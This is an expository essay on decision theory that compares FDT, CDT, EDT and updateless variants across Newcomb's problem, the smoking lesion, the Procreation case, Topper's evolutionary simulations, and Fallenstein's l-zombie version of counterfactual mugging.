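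Experience may not correct this. Demski imagines that the agent faces the two paths repeatedly and ought to learn to go left. He considers possible agents whose code contains an exception. After *N* turns, such an agent goes right if it has gone right on at most 1/*N* of them. Until the exception applies, a world containing this agent can look just like the real one. If a tenth of these worlds are very rewarding, then by about *N* = 10 there is likely to be one that makes going right look attractive. Whenever the real agent has gone right on less than a tenth of its turns, it is tempted to go right again. It never learns to go left more than about 90 percent of the time, so it averages 9.5 points a turn instead of 10. Demski admits that his account of how such an agent might reason is loose.

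Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals require the agent to imagine something even stranger. Suppose *U* is the agent's idea of its own goals, and going left is better according to *U*. If the agent goes right, then perhaps going right is best according to *U* after all, or the agent is really maximising something else, or it isn't maximising anything. A logical counterfactual holds the agent's *U*-maximising code fixed, so the agent has to imagine the first of these, which Taylor finds the hardest to imagine. She thinks an agent that intends to go right on the hundredth turn should expect to discover that its code is not that of a pure optimiser.

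This may be true, but it doesn't seem to answer Demski. He asked whether the payoffs in the imagined world match the real ones. An FDT agent with a correct graph supposes something impossible about its own output, but it keeps the right path's payoff at 5, so it goes left. The agent with the more coherent story expects 14.5. After the exchange, Demski found Taylor's approach more plausible but still thought it would fail on this problem.

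### The smoking lesion problem

Taylor noticed a resemblance to the smoking lesion problem. The more strange exceptions an agent makes, the more evidence it has that an unusual process produced it, just as smoking is evidence of having the lesion. She therefore expects policy-dependent source code to have a lot in common with EDT.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the problem, 99 percent of people with the lesion get cancer, compared with 1 percent of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose also that the lesion is present in 90 percent of people whose algorithm leads them to smoke and in 10 percent of people whose algorithm leads them to abstain.

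If an agent asks what history would have given her a smoker's algorithm, she should expect that history to include the lesion. Her chance of cancer is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 89.2 percent, and smoking is worth 0.108 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $109,000. With an abstainer's algorithm, her chance of cancer is 10.8 percent, and abstaining is worth $892,000. She therefore abstains, although smoking does her no harm. If she varies only her algorithm and holds the lesion fixed, her chance of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes, and smoking is better by $1,000.

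Yudkowsky and Soares describe offering a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take a single box, which takes effect before the predictor makes the forecast, and one to not smoke, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would eagerly accept the first and decline the second. If she changes her algorithm at six o'clock, the predictor scans something different at seven, but no change to her algorithm removes a lesion. This gives her a reason to let the forecast vary with her algorithm while holding the lesion fixed, without relying on impossible suppositions.

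### Editing the code as little as possible

A reader of Taylor's proposal suggested a simpler supposition: if the robot had done Y, its code would have been A′, which is identical to A except that it returns Y in this situation. The suggestion follows Judea Pearl's treatment of counterfactuals. Taylor accepted it as one way of implementing her proposal, and it seems to handle the awkward cases. The right path still gives a reward of 5 in the imagined world, because that reward doesn't depend on the agent's code. The lesion also stays the same. The predictor's forecast does change, because it scans A′.

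One drawback is that the imagined history doesn't explain how the robot ended up with A′ when the programmers set out to write A. Demski had complained that varying the code only moves the problem further back, to a conflict between the code and the process by which the programmers wrote it. But this conflict is less serious than a contradiction, because a cosmic ray could turn A into A′, whereas nothing could make A return something that it doesn't return.

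The supposition is also vague, because nothing settles exactly what the alternative code would be. Taylor agrees, but says that this doesn't matter in most decision problems and that we can sometimes assume a particular family of programs. Suppose the player's algorithm calculates the value of each choice and takes the better one. We could make it return "two boxes" by adding an exception for this problem, by making it prefer the lower value, or by making it greatly overestimate what a thousand dollars is worth. In each case the predictor foresees two-boxing and leaves box B empty. But the choice of edit would matter if the predictor fined people for having exceptions in their code, or if the player were going to use the same algorithm to buy a house tomorrow.

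The timing of the edit matters even in the simplest case. An edit at six o'clock changes the forecast, but one at half past seven comes after the scan and so favours taking both boxes by $1,000. Someone who wanted to change as little of history as possible would make the edit at the last moment, which would lead to the same advice as CDT. The player therefore needs some other reason to imagine the change before the scan.

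### Decisions and decision rules

These differences are easier to see in a diagram that shows the player's act and her algorithm separately. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a graph in which each ordinary variable has a second variable, its mechanism, that determines how it depends on the others. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the rule influences both the decision and the predictor's mechanism, which determines the prediction. The payoff depends on the decision and the prediction.

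An agent can use this graph to evaluate her options by conditioning or intervening on either her decision or her rule. If she *conditions* on a variable, she treats its value as evidence and revises her beliefs about everything connected with it, including its causes. If she *intervenes* on it, as with Pearl's "do" operator, she revises only her beliefs about its effects.

| What the agent does | Theory | Newcomb's problem | Two transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
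|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on her decision | EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Intervenes on her decision | CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| Conditions on her rule | Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Intervenes on her rule in one physical system | Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Intervenes on her rule wherever it operates | FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

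Intervening on the player's decision cuts it off from her rule, so her choice carries no information about the prediction, whereas intervening on the rule changes both the decision and the prediction. If the boxes are transparent, she must also ignore the fact that she can see a full box. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent who chose a rule but still took the full box as given would take both boxes.

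This distinction helps with Demski's objection. The agent who expects 14.5 from going right is conditioning on its rule, since it asks what the world is probably like if its code goes right. The agent who abstains from smoking because a smoker's algorithm suggests a lesion is also conditioning on its rule. If either agent intervened on its rule instead, the path and the lesion would stay as they were. Taylor doesn't say in her original proposal which operation she means, and the objection seems to count only against conditioning. MacDermott and colleagues worry less about conditioning. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

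The player could in principle find out by experiment what a physical intervention on her rule would do. She would gather people similar to herself, assign each a rule at random, let the predictor study them, and record their winnings. To find out what an intervention on her decision would do, she would instead assign *acts* at random, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. Both experiments are sound, but they answer different questions, and the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers is partly about which answer she should use.

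The graph also helps keep the transparent version consistent. If the predictor forecast what the player would actually do, a player whose rule is to take one box only if box B is *empty* would make every forecast wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the prediction depend on the player's rule, in particular on what she would do if she saw that box B was full.

The last two rows of the table differ only in the twin case. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the twins have identical source code, and each one's machine compiles the code into a policy. A physical intervention changes the result on one machine and leaves the other twin unchanged. A logical intervention changes how the code compiles everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues think the question of identifying with an algorithm comes down to whether the agent is choosing only for herself, here and now, or for all agents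 like her in situations like this. They add that this makes no difference to an evidential decision theorist, because her own decision is also evidence about similar agents' decisions. Everyone else faces a practical difficulty, because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn the effects of a logical intervention from observation or experiment.

### Policy-based causal decision theory

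If physical interventions are easier to understand, it would be useful to get the right answers from them alone. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes policy-based causal decision theory for this purpose. The agent intervenes on a variable for her policy. Its values are propositions of the form "be the kind of agent that takes act *a* in decision problem *D*", which is close to what Schwarz suggested. She chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

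EU(*a*) = sum over outcomes *o* of Cr(*o* | do(POLICY = takes *a* in *D*)) × U(*o*)

where Cr is her degree of belief and U is the value of the outcome. She takes one box, because the predictor's forecast is an effect of her policy. She also smokes, because the lesion is not. Barnett admits that the line between a policy and the things that merely influence it can look arbitrary. If the lesion counted as part of the policy, the agent would seem to have control over her cancer and would abstain.

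Barnett argues that if the player is free to choose her act in this problem, she is also free to choose among policies that differ over the problem, even though it may seem that nobody can choose what kind of agent to be. On this view, a policy is only a collection of pairs, each matching a decision problem with an act, so in choosing the act she chooses the pair.

But Barnett needs to limit this freedom. In one example, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. If she preregistered last year, she gets a $100 discount, but she doesn't know whether she did. Signing up gains her $50 if she preregistered and loses her $50 otherwise. If the probability that she preregistered is *p*, signing up has an expected value of $(100*p* − 50), so she should sign up only if *p* is at least a half. But the best complete policy is to preregister and then sign up, so an agent who chose among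 complete policies would sign up even if she had almost certainly forgotten to preregister. Barnett therefore treats two policies as different only if they differ on the act the agent is considering now.

The player also needed a reason to imagine the change happening before the scan, and Barnett offers one. The policy variable represents the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a robot, this is its original source code, even if someone first wrote it on a napkin. For a human, it is some collection of neurons, which in the player's case presumably existed before seven o'clock. Because this thing must *implement* the procedure, the agent can't go back as far as the initial state of a deterministic universe, which settles what she will choose but doesn't implement her way of choosing.

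Barnett uses this rule to answer an argument by Soares and Fallenstein. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy artificial agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost them $150 each unless the agent pays him $100, and he will release it only if he is confident the agent will pay. After he obtains the copy, the agent can modify itself to always refuse. Soares and Fallenstein claim that a CDT agent wouldn't do this even if it chose among policies, because its modification can't affect the researcher's copy. Barnett replies that the agent's policy is the original code, from which the researcher made the copy. What the agent decides now is already present in that code, so its policy does influence what the researcher expects.

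Barnett's rule also makes cooperation between twins depend on their origins. Suppose a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build a machine that runs it faithfully. The writing on the whiteboard is then the policy of both machines, and each machine cooperates because it reasons that a different policy would have changed both acts. MacDermott and colleagues say that updateless CDT defects against a twin with the same source code, because they apply the rule after the code has compiled. Barnett applies it earlier and gets cooperation without logical causation.

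Suppose instead that the professor just tells the students to build an agent that uses their favourite decision theory, and they independently build machines that run the same algorithm. Each machine's policy comes from its own student's design, so neither policy influences the other machine, and both machines defect. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, they get $1,000 each, while the machines built from the whiteboard get $1,000,000 each. Barnett thinks that "logical copy" is an incomplete description until we know how the copies came about. But in both cases, each machine can know that the other reasons exactly as it does, and it is hard to see why the professor's instructions should cost them $999,000 each. Anyone who finds the case for cooperation equally good in both cases will want a decision theory that considers more than physical interventions.

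### FDT as program search

A 2026 account presents FDT itself as a search for the best program. It describes the world as a program, Env, that takes the agent's policy program as its input and returns a payoff. The agent's task is to find

Policy* = argmax over Policy of Env(Policy)

If the predictor is perfect, Env runs the policy once to decide whether to fill box B and again to decide which boxes the player takes. The program "always take one box" gets $1,000,000, and "always take both" gets $1,000. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, Env runs the same policy for both prisoners, so the best program cooperates, regardless of where the twins came from. The agent puts in different programs and compares the results, so she never has to ask what would happen if a fixed program returned something else.

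On this account, followers of CDT and FDT disagree about the world, not about how to choose. CDT corresponds to a version of Env with an extra line that replaces the policy's answer after the predictor has finished. A cosmic ray could do this to a one-boxing robot by making it take both boxes at the last moment, and the robot would leave with $1,001,000. The player would be right to follow CDT if her choices worked like that, but she should take one box if the predictor can foresee everything that goes into her choice.

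Program search also avoids the problems with lucky worlds and lesions, because the agent in effect intervenes on her policy everywhere at once. Env stays the same whichever policy she puts into it, so the right path always yields 5, and her choice of policy can't be evidence about a lesion.

But someone has to write Env first, and that is most of the difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant observe that before we can consider putting different agents into a problem, we must divide the universe into an agent and a world with a hole for it. Newcomb's problem needs another hole where the predictor models the player. If that model is three lines long, Env should run the player's policy in place of those lines only if they came from studying her. Whether they did has to be settled before the search and can't be learned from it. The account also doesn't explain how an agent could learn from experience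 where the holes are, which was the problem with logical interventions too.

The account also departs from Yudkowsky and Soares's version of FDT, because its agent doesn't hold her own function fixed. She is closer to an FDT′ agent who swaps every model of herself along with her function, and a form of their objection still applies. At eight o'clock, the player's brain is running the search, not any of the candidate programs, and the predictor scanned that search at seven. To evaluate "always take both boxes", she puts that program into the predictor's model, but a predictor who had scanned the search would have found something that takes one box. She might be imagining that the search itself returns "two boxes", which is impossible, or that she had run a different program from the start, which is possible but which she can't now arrange. Either way, she uses the programs she compares to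 work out what the program she already runs should return, without becoming any of them.

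## Algorithms selected by evolution, learning or a designer

The player can't change which algorithm she has run, but evolution and learning led her to run it. Her ancestors left more descendants if they decided well, and her own brain has changed whenever a habit brought her praise or trouble. This history has therefore selected an algorithm that fits her surroundings to some degree. That fit may not give her a reason to choose one way rather than another.

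*You’re in Newcomb’s Box*, an essay from LessWrong, takes this further step. We might say that a knife has a handle because the handle will be useful. This is normally shorthand for a story about a maker who had the use in mind. The essay argues that one-boxers should take such explanations more literally. If box B holds a million because the player is going to leave the other box behind, then perhaps she exists because she is going to have many children. We can set out the argument like this:

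1. My algorithm is here because its outputs did well.
2. If its output in this situation were different, selection would not have kept it.
3. So my output now bears on whether I exist, or on which world I am in.

The first premise is broadly true of everyone, but it implies nothing about the present choice without the second. The second premise matters especially to an agent who uses policy-dependent source code, because if she supposes that she had different code all along, she must also suppose a history that produced it.

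### When selection depended on this output

The second premise can be true. Suppose a designer has written thousands of programs, each designed to get as much money as possible. She reads each one's code and works out what it would do if it were shown $1,000 in one transparent box and $1,000,000 in another. She deletes the programs that would take both boxes and keeps those that would take only the $1,000,000, though she misjudges 1 percent of the programs. One of the programs she kept is now shown exactly these boxes.

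If this program were going to take both boxes, the designer would almost certainly have deleted it. If a deleted program gets nothing, then under FDT taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010. Under CDT, the program takes both, because the designer can no longer delete it. This is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, with the program's existence in place of the million, so the argument from selection gives a two-boxer no new reason to change her mind.

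For the human player, the second premise usually fails. Two algorithms could agree about hunting, sharing food and raising children, and differ only in whether they take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. If her ancestors never met a predictor, both algorithms would have left the same number of descendants, so selection could not have favored either one, and she would still exist if hers were the two-boxing one.

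It also fails if selection responded to something that merely accompanied the output. Suppose the player's ancestors prospered because their neighbours helped people with honest faces. If an honest face doesn't depend on actually keeping promises, a promise-breaker with such a face would have prospered too. So the player can't conclude that she exists because she is going to keep her promise today. That would be the same mistake as treating a predictor who looks up her nationality as one who studies her reasoning. However, faces may reveal more than this example assumes. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, the computer scientist Noah Topper argues that people can partly see each other's intentions, as poker players do, and that people may have evolved to be trustworthy for this reason. If so, the premise is partly true of promises, though still not of predictors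 and boxes.

The example about having children fails for both reasons. Evolution gave people desires that tended to produce descendants, such as sexual desire and affection for babies, but this involved no prediction of what a particular woman would decide at thirty. Her parents had already had her, and her decision can't have influenced theirs unless they were relying on a prediction of it. Her choice may be evidence about her genes, since a weak desire for children could run in families, but that makes the case like the smoking lesion problem. Her decision doesn't determine which genes she has, so an FDT agent who would smoke can also stay childless.

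Learning can select a person's algorithm for its outputs without determining whether that person exists. Suppose a boy's parents praised him whenever he shared his sweets, and he now shares without thinking. His parents responded to this output in this kind of situation, so if he had tended to refuse, they would have scolded him until his habits changed. But he would still exist, with somewhat different habits. Only someone who identifies him with his present algorithm could say that *he* would not have been there. If he is instead a person whose brain runs an algorithm, learning selects only among his possible habits.

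### A father who faced the same choice

The second premise is more likely to be true if one of the agent's ancestors faced the same decision. In Schwarz's Procreation example, from *On Functional Decision Theory*, a man deciding whether to have children has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT.

Suppose never existing is worth 0, a miserable life with children 60, and a happy childless life 100. Let *p* be the probability that the man's father computed the same function on the same input. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would exist only with probability 1 − *p*, so childlessness has an expected value of 100 × (1 − *p*). Having children is worth 60, so FDT recommends it if *p* is above 0.4. Under CDT, the man knows that he already exists, so he compares 100 with 60 and stays childless.

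Readers of Schwarz's critique defended FDT in several ways. One argued that the case is impossible, because if the father had children only because *his* father had faced the same choice, the chain must go back forever or end with an ancestor who had no such reason and would have stayed childless. Another argued that the father's and son's choices aren't really the same, because the son has a reason to have children if his existence may depend on it, but nothing in the description gives the father that reason.

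Schwarz answered that the man has *reason to believe* that his father faced the same choice, but needn't be certain. This seems enough to make the case possible. FDT takes the agent's beliefs as its input, and the first man in the chain could have had the same misleading evidence about his own father. He would then have had children for the same mistaken reason as his descendants.

A third reader objected that the comparison with CDT is unfair, because a childless CDT agent gets a happy life whereas a childless FDT agent gets no life. This objection relies on FDT's own evaluation of the options. A living FDT agent who somehow stayed childless would be as happy as anyone else, so the objection is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that FDT evaluates options correctly.

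A better defence is to accept the case and consider the whole family. If the father's beliefs didn't match the son's, FDT doesn't connect their choices, and the son can stay childless. If their beliefs did match, the father had the same reason to have children as the son has now, and he accepted the same misery. A son who stays childless then benefits from a rule that his father followed but he won't. Every generation in a family of FDT agents gets a life worth 60, whereas in a family of CDT agents the first man gets 100 and has no descendants.

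This shows why FDT might be a good rule for the family, but the man was asking how he should live. Schwarz doesn't see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. He is right about the men who exist and face the choice, because the CDT agents average 100 and the FDT agents 60. FDT does better only if we also count the people who would otherwise never have been born.

### FDT agents in a simulated population

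Topper hoped that watching which agents spread would help settle what it means to be rational. In his simulations, agents of several types play a game for 100 rounds in each generation. The program then copies 1 percent of the agents, preferentially choosing high earners, and removes 1 percent, preferentially choosing low earners. It also reassigns 0.1 percent of them to a random type.

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma among 10,000 agents. If both players cooperate, each gets 7 points, and if both defect, each gets 4. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets 1. The population starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, Defectors and Cooperators. Defectors, who represent followers of CDT, always defect, and Cooperators always cooperate. Before playing, each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type that is right 90 percent of the time.

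In the first generation, an FDT agent cooperates only if the signal says that its opponent is also an FDT agent. Topper assumes that two FDT agents who receive the same signal always make the same choice. His calculations give these average scores:

| Type | Against a Defector | Against a Cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| Defector | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
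| Cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

FDT agents do slightly worse than Defectors against the other two types, because they sometimes cooperate by mistake. They more than make up for this by cooperating with each other, and they come to dominate the population.

This advantage depends on how well the agents can recognise each other. When the signal is right 60 percent of the time or less, FDT agents always defect and spread no faster than Defectors. At about 65 percent, they eventually take over. This is because, with the payoffs used, once the Cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, cooperating is better for an FDT agent than defecting only if the signal is right more than about 64 percent of the time. Topper also tried six sets of random prisoner's dilemma payoffs and reports that FDT did well.

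He then started the population with many more Defectors than FDT agents. With mutation, the FDT agents still took over, but without it, the ratio stayed at about nine Defectors to one FDT agent. Topper concludes that FDT can invade a population of CDT agents. But he also says that the FDT agents began cooperating only when the two types were about equally common. Until then they behaved exactly like Defectors and earned the same, so their payoffs can't explain why they spread. Mutation probably explains it, since reassigning agents at random pushes any lopsided population towards equality.

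Topper's description of this run is also hard to reconcile with his formula. With the original payoffs and a 90 percent signal, an FDT agent should cooperate if the signal makes it at least 56 percent likely that the opponent is another FDT agent. If everyone else in the population is a Defector, the signal can meet that threshold once FDT agents are about 6.5 percent of the total. At 10 percent, they should already have been cooperating and gaining ground without help from mutation.

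The second game is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, played by 3,000 agents split evenly between CDT and FDT. The prizes are 10,000 and 1,000, and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. An FDT agent averages 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910, and a CDT agent averages 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. FDT takes over so quickly that starting with only CDT agents makes no difference after 200 generations. In six runs with random prizes and predictor accuracies, FDT quickly took over in three, where the predictors were right at least 68.9 percent of the time. FDT also recommends taking both boxes when the predictor is too unreliable or the prizes are too similar, which may explain the other three runs.

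In the third game, everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to match two thirds of the average guess. A third of the agents guess at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. In the first round the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05. The average is 31.58, and two thirds of that is 21.05, so the FDT agents are exactly right. The population eventually settles at about 78 percent FDT agents and 22 percent CDT agents.

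But Topper programmed the CDT agents to ignore each other when estimating the average, and he admits that this makes their behaviour rather shallow. CDT doesn't require this, because a CDT agent who believes that her guess has no influence on the other guesses can still predict them. If all the non-random agents expected each other to reason well, they would guess 20, which would be exactly right because the average would be 30. FDT's advantage in this game therefore seems to come from how Topper modelled CDT.

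He made assumptions that helped FDT in the other games too. Running FDT carries no penalty, and agents can read each other or face a predictor that reads them. No agent in the prisoner's dilemma follows the simple rule "cooperate with anyone who appears to be my own type, and defect otherwise". Such agents would have scored exactly what the FDT agents scored in the first generation, without any theory of functions and their outputs. Selection responds to what agents do, so the simulation can't show that FDT's reasoning is right.

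The simulation also gives little support to the argument from selection. Only 1 percent of agents disappear in each generation, and even low earners usually survive. Based on the average scores, an FDT agent's chance of being copied in the first generation is about 1.3 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for a Defector. An FDT agent should therefore conclude that it would probably still exist if it had earned as little as a Defector.

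### Installing an algorithm and choosing an act

Which algorithm spreads is a different question from which one a designer should install, because the designer may want something other than many copies. A designer who cared only about the happiness of the man in the Procreation case would give him CDT, even though his family would die out. What it is rational for him to do now may be a separate question from both.

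In his critique of FDT, Schwarz distinguishes designing an agent from deciding what to do in a particular situation. He accepts that FDT agents sometimes do better over a lifetime because they face better choices. For example, a blackmailer has less reason to threaten someone he knows won't pay. Schwarz thinks this matters to an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its whole life. But if somebody is already threatening to ruin you unless you pay a dollar, Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT often recommends refusing, unless the blackmailer is likely enough to have ignored your disposition.

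Even the engineer has no general reason to choose FDT, because somebody might give CDT agents excellent options and FDT agents terrible ones. A reader replied that any decision theory could face someone who treats its followers this way, so the possibility can't count against FDT in particular. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to fair problems, in which the result depends only on how the agent behaves or would behave in the problem at hand. Schwarz answers that a follower of CDT won't regard Newcomb's problem as fair in this sense, since the result also depends on what is already in the box.

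The engineer could also change what the agent wants instead of how it decides. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse under CDT, and blackmailers will learn to leave him alone. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others, and he suggests that evolution may have done something similar with us. With Topper's payoffs, an agent who cared about her opponent's points as much as her own would always cooperate, because cooperating raises their combined points from 11 to 14 if the opponent cooperates and from 8 to 11 if the opponent defects. But she would earn only what the Cooperators earned, so selection would favour caring about others more selectively.

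One of FDT's defenders objected that this gives up the distinction between goals and strategies. He proposed treating decision problems like a programmer's tests, where we give the theory a problem and check whether it returns the highest-scoring strategy. He claimed that only FDT passes them all. Schwarz replied that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his own standard FDT fails every test he discussed.

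Schwarz wasn't sure that every artificial system should follow CDT, since it is sometimes better to design the larger system as a single agent. A reader described a plane with three identical autopilots that obeys whatever command at least two of them give. Each autopilot can work out that the other two will agree, so its own command normally makes no difference. It matters only if the others have failed, and then the autopilot should land at the nearest airport. The reader suspected that CDT autopilots would therefore never reach their destination. Schwarz thought CDT's advice depended on further details, but he suggested building each autopilot to decide as if the others weren't there.

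*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues more bluntly that decision theories are about which acts are rational, not about which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. It describes a case in which everybody in the world is asleep, and a predictor wakes you only if he forecasts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9 percent of the time, and waking up is very good for you.

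The second premise of the argument from selection is also true in this case, because the predictor based his decision on exactly this act. Suppose being awake is worth 100 and losing the leg subtracts 10. Under FDT, cutting it off is worth 0.999 × 90 ≈ 89.9, and keeping it is worth 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. The essay replies that after thirty years you are certain that you woke up, so cutting off your leg now achieves nothing. It accepts that, before the predictor looked, you would want to be disposed to cut it off, but denies that this makes the act rational.

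It also disputes the claim that FDT gets agents more of what they want. In the smoking lesion problem, people who follow EDT smoke less and so are healthier on average, yet FDT's supporters don't accept this as evidence for EDT. They say that the only gains that count are those that depend on the agent's decision algorithm. CDT's supporters could just as well count only the gains that an act causes. On this view, each theory does best by its own standard, and comparing their results can't show which standard is right.

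Some of FDT's defenders accept the conclusion. One reader of the essay thought that cutting off the leg was correct, though he wasn't sure he would have the courage. Others offered less extreme cases. In one, two people can bet on a fair coin, with a win paying $2 and a loss costing $1, and each can tell whether the other would pay after losing. Someone who thinks it irrational to pay once the coin has landed will never get to make this bet, although it is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average. The reply to these cases was that everyone already knows CDT can give people unfortunate dispositions.

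Parfit's hitchhiker further challenges the distinction. In this well-known problem, a driver will take a person stranded in a desert to town only if he thinks she will pay him when they arrive. The essay's author thinks paying in town would be irrational, but that in the desert you should want to bind yourself to paying. Asked whether he would actually pay, he said it would depend on his psychology. An FDT agent doesn't need to bind herself, because she will still think paying is rational once she is in town. Topper describes this as commitment without giving anything up. He adds that you would want your friends to know about FDT so that you could rely on them, but a two-boxer could want that too.

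Another defender asked whether a rational agent is supposed to follow the verdict that two-boxing is rational. If she does, the predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty. If she doesn't, she does one thing while judging another to be rational. A philosopher in the discussion accepted the second possibility, holding that the ideal agent takes one box even though the ideal act is to take both. The defender found this incoherent, but it is consistent if the "ideal" agent is the one with the best character and the "ideal" act is the best one available. It does mean that a person with the best character won't act on the correct theory of rational choice in Newcomb's problem, and FDT's supporters want a theory that she can act on.

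## Whether an algorithm can assume that it is being run

If a predictor wakes only people who would later cut off a leg, someone who would keep her leg almost never wakes up. There is still a fact about what she would have done, and the predictor acts on it. Similarly, an abstract algorithm has outputs whether or not anything computes them. So if the player identifies with an algorithm, it isn't obvious that she can conclude from seeing the room that a brain is running it, because the algorithm contains the step "I can see the room, so I must be real" even if nothing ever runs it.

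### Algorithms that nobody runs

Benja Fallenstein, who worked with Soares on idealized decision theory, calls such an algorithm an l-zombie, short for "logical zombie". The name comes from the zombies of philosophy, which have human bodies and behave exactly as people do but have no experiences. An l-zombie is a bodiless program that is never run. If somebody did run it, it would compute a particular person's thoughts and her interactions with a simulated environment, and it would report that it was conscious. Fallenstein assumes for the sake of argument that a program has no experiences until something physical runs it, so an l-zombie has none.

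Fallenstein doubts that there are any l-zombies, because the universe is probably infinite, in which case every possible human brain exists somewhere. But this isn't certain, and in a small universe most possible people would be l-zombies. If a person in a small universe can't treat her own experience as evidence, she should conclude that she is almost certainly one of them. It doesn't help her that the world seems to follow simple laws, because even if it does, her only evidence that those laws produce *her* is that she exists.

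Fallenstein is unwilling to accept this conclusion and suggests a way to avoid it. Suppose that everyone who seems to have experiences concludes "I exist". The l-zombies' algorithms contain the same inference, and it is wrong in their case, but nobody experiences the mistake. Every conscious being who makes the inference is right, which seems good enough to justify it.

This result is good, though, only if l-zombies' mistakes cause no harm. Fallenstein describes a version of counterfactual mugging in which they do cause harm. A predictor has tossed a coin that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads, and it landed heads. He now asks you whether to create an AI that would secure humanity's future or destroy humanity. If the coin had landed tails, he would have done the opposite of what he predicted you would ask for if it landed heads.

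Someone who would ask him to save humanity therefore gives it a 0.1 percent chance of surviving, and someone who would ask him to destroy it gives it a 99.9 percent chance. A person who trusts her experience is sure that the coin landed heads, so she asks him to save humanity. But if it had landed tails, the person who would have heard "heads" would be an l-zombie, and the predictor would still have acted on her choice. As a mathematical object, her algorithm exists in both worlds, so it has no evidence about how the coin landed. Fallenstein concludes that she should ask him to destroy humanity.

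This gives UDT a justification that doesn't depend on what anyone would have wanted to commit to in advance. Fallenstein had earlier thought that advance commitment was the only reason to choose this way. Suppose the predictor tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned Alpha Centauri purple on tails. You have always known that Alpha Centauri isn't purple, so you never had a motive to make yourself someone who asks for destruction. Fallenstein came to think that you should probably ask for it anyway, because the argument from Alpha Centauri's color assumes that you aren't an l-zombie.

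Fallenstein also asks how you should feel about choosing destruction, since the choice has very probably saved humanity. You should be deeply sad, because if anyone is there to feel anything, the coin landed heads and humanity is about to die. You should therefore take your experience into account in your beliefs but not in your decision. This is consistent but odd, since you believe with good reason that the coin landed heads, yet you have humanity destroyed because of what would have happened on tails.

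### Whether an unrun procedure has an output

Several readers thought it was confused to talk about an l-zombie making a mistake, because an l-zombie can't say anything unless somebody runs it, and then it is no longer an l-zombie. One of them gave the example of a program called MaybeZombie. In a world where someone runs it, it says "I am conscious" and is right, and in a world where nobody runs it, it isn't conscious but says nothing. The statement is false only if we combine what the program says in the first world with its lack of consciousness in the second.

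Scott Garrabrant replied that pi has a googolth digit even though nobody has calculated it, and that a decision procedure has an output in the same sense. Another reader compared an l-zombie to a pocket calculator that nobody ever switches on, which will never display the sum of 6 and 9. By the end, the two nearly agreed. The abstract function has the sentence "I believe I am conscious" as its value, but an l-zombie does nothing in the world until something runs it. Asking what an unrun procedure would return is no more unusual than asking, as statisticians do, what a field would have yielded with a fertiliser that nobody put on it.

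The objection seems to show that a person who is thinking "I exist" can't be wrong. It doesn't remove the l-zombie's influence on the predictor, who needs to know only what the procedure would return. If the predictor can learn this only by running the procedure, however, then somebody did hear "heads" inside his simulation.

### Simulating a person and reasoning about her

We can often learn what a program would do without running it. Suppose we can't read a program's code, but we know that it returned 2 for 1, 10 for 5 and 200 for 100. We can guess that it would return 20,000 for 10,000. Someone who reads the code of a program that launches missiles can also work out what it would do without launching any.

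In other cases the distinction disappears. One of Fallenstein's readers imagined a man who claims that his computer can't run the programming language JavaScript, and that he only has a tool that reads JavaScript code and works out what it would do if it were run. Such a tool is a JavaScript interpreter, so his computer does run the code. If a predictor worked out every step of the player's thinking in this way, we could hardly deny that he had run her algorithm.

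But the predictor may not need to simulate the player in full. Fallenstein noted that we can be fairly sure how Yudkowsky would respond to counterfactual mugging just from reading his comments on LessWrong. Similarly, the predictor in Newcomb's problem might copy every neuron in the player's brain, or he might just follow the short argument for taking one box and see that she would accept it. FDT treats these methods as equivalent if both forecasts depend on her function's output, but they are very different if she wants to know whether she could be inside the predictor's model.

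Demski debated with Chris Leong, who also writes about decision theory on LessWrong, how these questions are related. Leong began by saying that even a perfect predictor need not run a conscious simulation, since it might work from a person's general characteristics. Demski agreed that there are two standards. For decision theory, a model must be detailed enough that its result depends on your choice. For there to be a question of whether you are living in the model, it must apparently also be detailed enough to be conscious, and a model could meet the first standard without meeting the second.

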